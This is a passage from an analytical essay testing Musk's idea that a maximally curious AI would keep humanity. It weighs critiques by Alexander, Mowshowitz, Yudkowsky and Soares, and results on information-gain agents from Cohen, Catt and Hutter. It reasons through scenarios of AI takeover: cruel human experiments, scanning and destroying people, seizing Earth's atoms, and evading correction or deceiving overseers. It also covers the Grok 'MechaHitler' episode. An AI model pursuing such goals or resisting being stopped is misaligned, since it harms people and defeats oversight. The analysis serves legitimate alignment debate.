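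The theory of knowledge-seeking agents supports part of this. An information-gain agent has an incentive to avoid traps in which it can learn nothing more. A world without people is not strictly a trap, but it offers fewer things to observe, and extinction is irreversible. An agent that plans far ahead and suspects that people still have something to teach it therefore has a reason to keep them, even if no one has taught it morality. Planning further ahead strengthens this reason because the agent counts more of the observations it would lose.

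### What Musk has said since

In July 2025 Musk said that AI would "most likely" be good for mankind (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). By 2026 he still recommended curiosity but expressed more doubt. On Cheeky Pint he argued that xAI's mission of understanding the universe implies spreading intelligence, because nobody can understand the universe without existing, and wanting to see what becomes of humanity. He called these probabilities, not certainties, and did not think people would control something vastly more intelligent than they are. In August 2026 he wrote "I hope AI is nice to us" (Teslarati, 2026, *Elon Musk says he 'hopes AI is nice to us'*).

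In October 2026 Elon Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that the most important principles for a safe AI were truth-seeking and curiosity about everything in the universe. According to a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he expected a curious system to regard humanity as a valuable specimen of evolution. He thought it would probably watch people from a distance without interfering, much as people do with chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

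Musk has also begun to use arguments unrelated to curiosity. In December 2026 he suggested that an AI's goal could be to maximise the freedom of action of all humans, according to a second 虎嗅网 translation, also titled *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). Somebody has to choose that moral goal, and the 2023 plan was meant to avoid such choices. In the same interview he said that people could serve as a safeguard if digital intelligence proved fragile, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* reported. This gives an AI a reason to keep people only while it doubts its own reliability, so the reason weakens as the AI improves.

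Seeking truth would not ensure that an AI keeps what people value either. Musk argues that a machine with false beliefs can't discover new physics, and that forcing an AI to lie or accept contradictory axioms could make it do terrible things. Patel objected that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries while working for terrible governments. Musk replied that they were stuck in systems they couldn't escape. This may excuse some of the physicists, but it doesn't answer Patel's objection, because true beliefs about physics are compatible with almost any goal.

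### Is noise more interesting than people?

Scott Alexander replied to Musk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. One of his objections was that people may be more complex than moon rocks by information theory's definitions, but random noise is more complex than people. An AI that valued complexity could therefore behave well in training and later want to replace people with noise. He called this example exaggerated but suspected that most formal definitions of curiosity have a "superstimulus", something that scores extremely well even though people would find it very boring.

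Alexander's objection holds if the AI measures complexity by entropy or by the length of the shortest description, because no arrangement of people could score as high as the same amount of matter arranged at random. The objection mostly fails if the AI measures information gain. Fresh static soon stops changing the beliefs of an agent with reasonable hypotheses, so the agent has no reason to produce more.

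His wider suspicion holds up much better. The wall of covered coins can be such a superstimulus for an information-gain agent, and the encryption device is one for a limited agent rewarded for compression progress. Replacing complexity with information gain removes one dull attraction but leaves others.

Alexander also imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system so that it could be certain of every fact about what was left. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk had said that a curious AI would want to know where humanity will go, and Mowshowitz answers that the question is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

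The objection that a curious AI would destroy things to reduce its uncertainty depends on what the AI is uncertain about. Suppose a wall holds 1,000 covered coins. An agent rewarded for being certain about the wall's present state could melt all the coins, reducing its uncertainty from 1,000 bits to zero. KL-KSA, the ideal information-gain agent, would gain nothing by melting them. If its hypotheses cover how the coins landed, it would still not know how they landed, and it could no longer find out. The objection therefore fails against KL-KSA, but it would succeed against an AI whose designer had defined understanding the universe as having few open questions about it.

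Alexander also gives the example of an AI that is curious only about things that already exist, so it stops people from having children, who would complicate matters. An information-gain agent would not have this motive, because future children would give it more to observe.

### Studying people without caring for them

Alexander's other main objection is that studying something is different from caring for it. He points out that fruit flies fascinate many researchers, "but this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. He writes that scientists have sometimes raised colonies of happy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat struggles before it drowns.

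Information gain makes this objection stronger because it rewards an agent for experiments whose results it can't predict, with no penalty for any suffering they cause. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that a group of well-fed people will stay healthy, but thinks a group deprived of sleep in some new way is equally likely to recover or not. The expected gain from a yes-or-no result can't exceed the result's entropy, which is about 0.08 bits for the well-fed group and 1 bit for the sleep-deprived group. If recovery depends on a biological law the agent doesn't know, and not on chance, the agent could learn about 12 times as much from depriving people of sleep.

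Greater capability alone wouldn't make a curious AI keep what people value. Better inference and longer planning would make it better at designing experiments, and some of the most informative ones could be cruel. People restrict research on human subjects because they value the subjects, and a designer who wanted the AI to do the same would have to add that value to its objective. Musk's comparison with chimpanzees illustrates the problem. People probably keep nature reserves at least partly because they think chimpanzees matter, and chimpanzees in a reserve still don't control their own future.

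### Are free and happy people an efficient source of truths?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths. They make this argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in its online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*.

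An AI that maximises information would keep people only if they yielded more of it than anything else the AI could do with the same matter and energy. Mowshowitz makes this criticism of the comparison with rocks, which shows only that people are more informative than one poor alternative. Musk would presumably reply that keeping Earth takes few resources, but that is not enough, because a maximiser takes small gains as well as large ones.

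Patel had pressed Musk on the same point, asking why an AI wouldn't be more interested in what it could turn people into, or in its robots. Musk answered that the extra robots would be identical copies, so they would add little. Mowshowitz replies that the AI could make its robots different from one another, which seems right. Musk's argument gives no reason to think that humans are the most informative thing an AI could arrange.

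Much of what the AI could learn from people concerns things they have in common, such as how memory works or how groups form, and it could learn most of this from a small fraction of them. The total information gained about such a constant grows by about half a bit each time the data doubles, as it does for a coin of unknown bias. If each person supplies one observation, 8 million people, a thousandth of humanity, yield about 11.5 bits about the constant, which is about 70% of the 16.4 bits that all 8 billion yield.

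Freedom may itself be worth studying, and an AI couldn't learn how free societies develop by watching people in cages. This is a point in Musk's favour, since it gives the AI a reason to leave some people free. But it might leave only a few societies free, to compare with others it controlled.

Yudkowsky and Soares's objection therefore still applies when the AI seeks information gain instead of complexity. It does not show that a curious AI would necessarily kill everyone. If people were an unusually rich source of information and the AI had plenty of other resources, it might keep many people alive, but it would choose how many and how they lived to suit its research.

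### How long would people stay interesting?

An AI that destroys people loses only the data it hasn't yet collected from them. Suppose human behaviour follows fixed laws with a billion unknown constants, and the AI observes people at a steady rate. As before, it learns half a bit about each constant every time its data doubles. The table compares what it learns this way in a year with what it could learn by uncovering one covered coin per second, if it treats every pattern of coins as a hypothesis.

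| Year | Gain from observing people | Gain from uncovering coins |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 500 million bits | 32 million bits |
| 10th | 76 million bits | 32 million bits |
| 24th | 31 million bits | 32 million bits |
| 101st | 7 million bits | 32 million bits |

From the 24th year on, this agent would prefer the coins. An agent that could uncover 1,000 coins per second would prefer them by the second year at the latest, because its speed would not increase the number of laws of human behaviour there are to discover.

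The agent might instead count every detail of people's lives as something to learn. If each of 8 billion people supplied 100 bits per second, the total would be 800 billion bits per second, and it would not decline as long as there were people. But 800 machines that each wrote a billion random bits per second to hidden disks would supply just as much. An agent that counts particular facts would therefore stay interested in both people and random bits. If it counted only fixed laws, it would lose interest in the random bits, but it would gradually lose interest in people too.

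Human societies could escape this dilemma by changing. A new science, language or style of music is a new regularity, and people may go on inventing such things as long as they exist. This is probably the best argument for Musk's proposal, because it explains why a curious AI might value a living society over a finished record of one. But the argument doesn't favour human societies in particular. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting.

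An AI could also record people and then do without them. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everybody, destroy the originals and run simulations, many of them crude. Whether the originals would still be worth keeping to an information-gain agent depends on

remaining gain = I(θ ; future observations of people | records already made)

where θ stands for the agent's hypotheses about the world. The gain is zero if the records already tell the agent everything that further observation would. A scan would hardly ever be that good, because small errors in a model of a society would probably grow until its history no longer matched the real one. An agent that wanted to know what happens to these particular people would still need the originals. An agent that wanted only the general laws could learn them from simulations of similar people, and better scanners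 and faster computers would bring that day closer.

A comparison Musk made in December 2026 suggests how a curious AI's interest in humanity might end. Asked why aliens haven't made contact, he guessed that they would take one look at humanity and move on, as a boat's passengers would on seeing an island of chimpanzees, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026). The chimpanzees are safe as long as nobody on the boat wants the island for anything else. Alexander expects that an AI would eventually want Earth's atoms for other research, such as building a very large particle accelerator.

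### Could anyone make an AI that is only curious?

Alexander also doubts that a company could build the AI Musk describes. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals lead to the same behaviour in training. An AI could explore the jungles of Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune, and still be curious only by one of the bad definitions. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that training an AI to seek truth doesn't make it care about truth.

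Some point to xAI's model, Grok. In 2025, after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode is good evidence that xAI could not reliably produce the behaviour it wanted, but we can infer little from it about what a much more capable system would pursue.

Musk concedes on Cheeky Pint that an AI might not adhere to its mission. He proposes testing AIs against reality, because a rocket with a design error blows up, and building tools that trace a mistake to its origin inside the model. Patel points out that an AI can get the physics right and still deceive people about what it has done. Alexander argues that if the result is wrong, a developer can tell an AI that follows orders to stop, but has lost control of an AI that is only curious.

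### Exploring until something breaks

Curiosity can also be dangerous to the curious agent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that receive a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. To meet this guarantee, an agent has to explore enough that it can't overlook a better policy forever.

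Cohen and colleagues prove that, for such an agent, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event becomes inaccessible if the agent eventually has no recognizable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. For an advanced agent in the real world, they count the second outcome as incapacitation, because almost any powerful tool can be used for self-destruction.

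In the proof, an agent tries some plan nine times and then gives it up for good. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth attempt, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's observations can't rule this environment out. If the agent never makes the tenth attempt, it stays below the optimum in that environment forever, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent therefore has to repeat every plan infinitely often, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 4 in 100,000.

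The theorem assumes that the real environment has no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum, because an agent that had found one could safely stop exploring. A second theorem covers agents whose shortfall disappears only on average over time, and its conclusion is slightly weaker. Neither theorem gives a time for the disaster, so it could be extremely far off.

The results apply to BayesExp and Inq even if a heaven exists. Both agents pursue an external reward but explore for information gain. Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem covers much more than the agent's own destruction. By the same reasoning, human extinction would eventually happen if such an agent kept having some chance of causing it and could in principle recognise it in its observations, unless the opportunities ended.

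KL-KSA falls outside the theorem, because information is its only reward and it has no guarantee of doing well on an external one. It weighs the danger of an experiment against the learning it would lose. If an experiment yields g bits at once and then destroys the agent with probability p, and the agent expects to learn V more bits if it survives, it runs the experiment when

g > p · V

An agent with 1,000 bits left to learn refuses an experiment that yields 1 bit but carries a 1% risk of destroying the agent, because the expected loss is 10 bits. With only 10 bits left, the expected loss is 0.1 bits and the agent accepts. An agent that has already learned most of what it can is therefore more willing to risk its own destruction. If it values people only for the information they still hold, it is also more willing to risk their lives once it has learned most of what it can from them.

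A reward-seeking agent without the guarantee, such as AIXI, may become cautious and stop exploring. In one example by Cohen and colleagues, a simplified version of AIXI can take a safe action that gives half a point at every step, or a second action that may start to give a full point at some unknown time. Testing the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed test at step 100, testing again would lower its expected value to at most 0.46, so the agent never tests again. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable.

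Their remedy is an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human. It does this more often when it expects to gain more information. They prove that Mentee's reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. The proof assumes that the mentor's way of acting is among the agent's hypotheses, and the arrangement is safe only if the mentor won't cause the disaster. Mentee is also not guaranteed to find anything that the mentor would never try.
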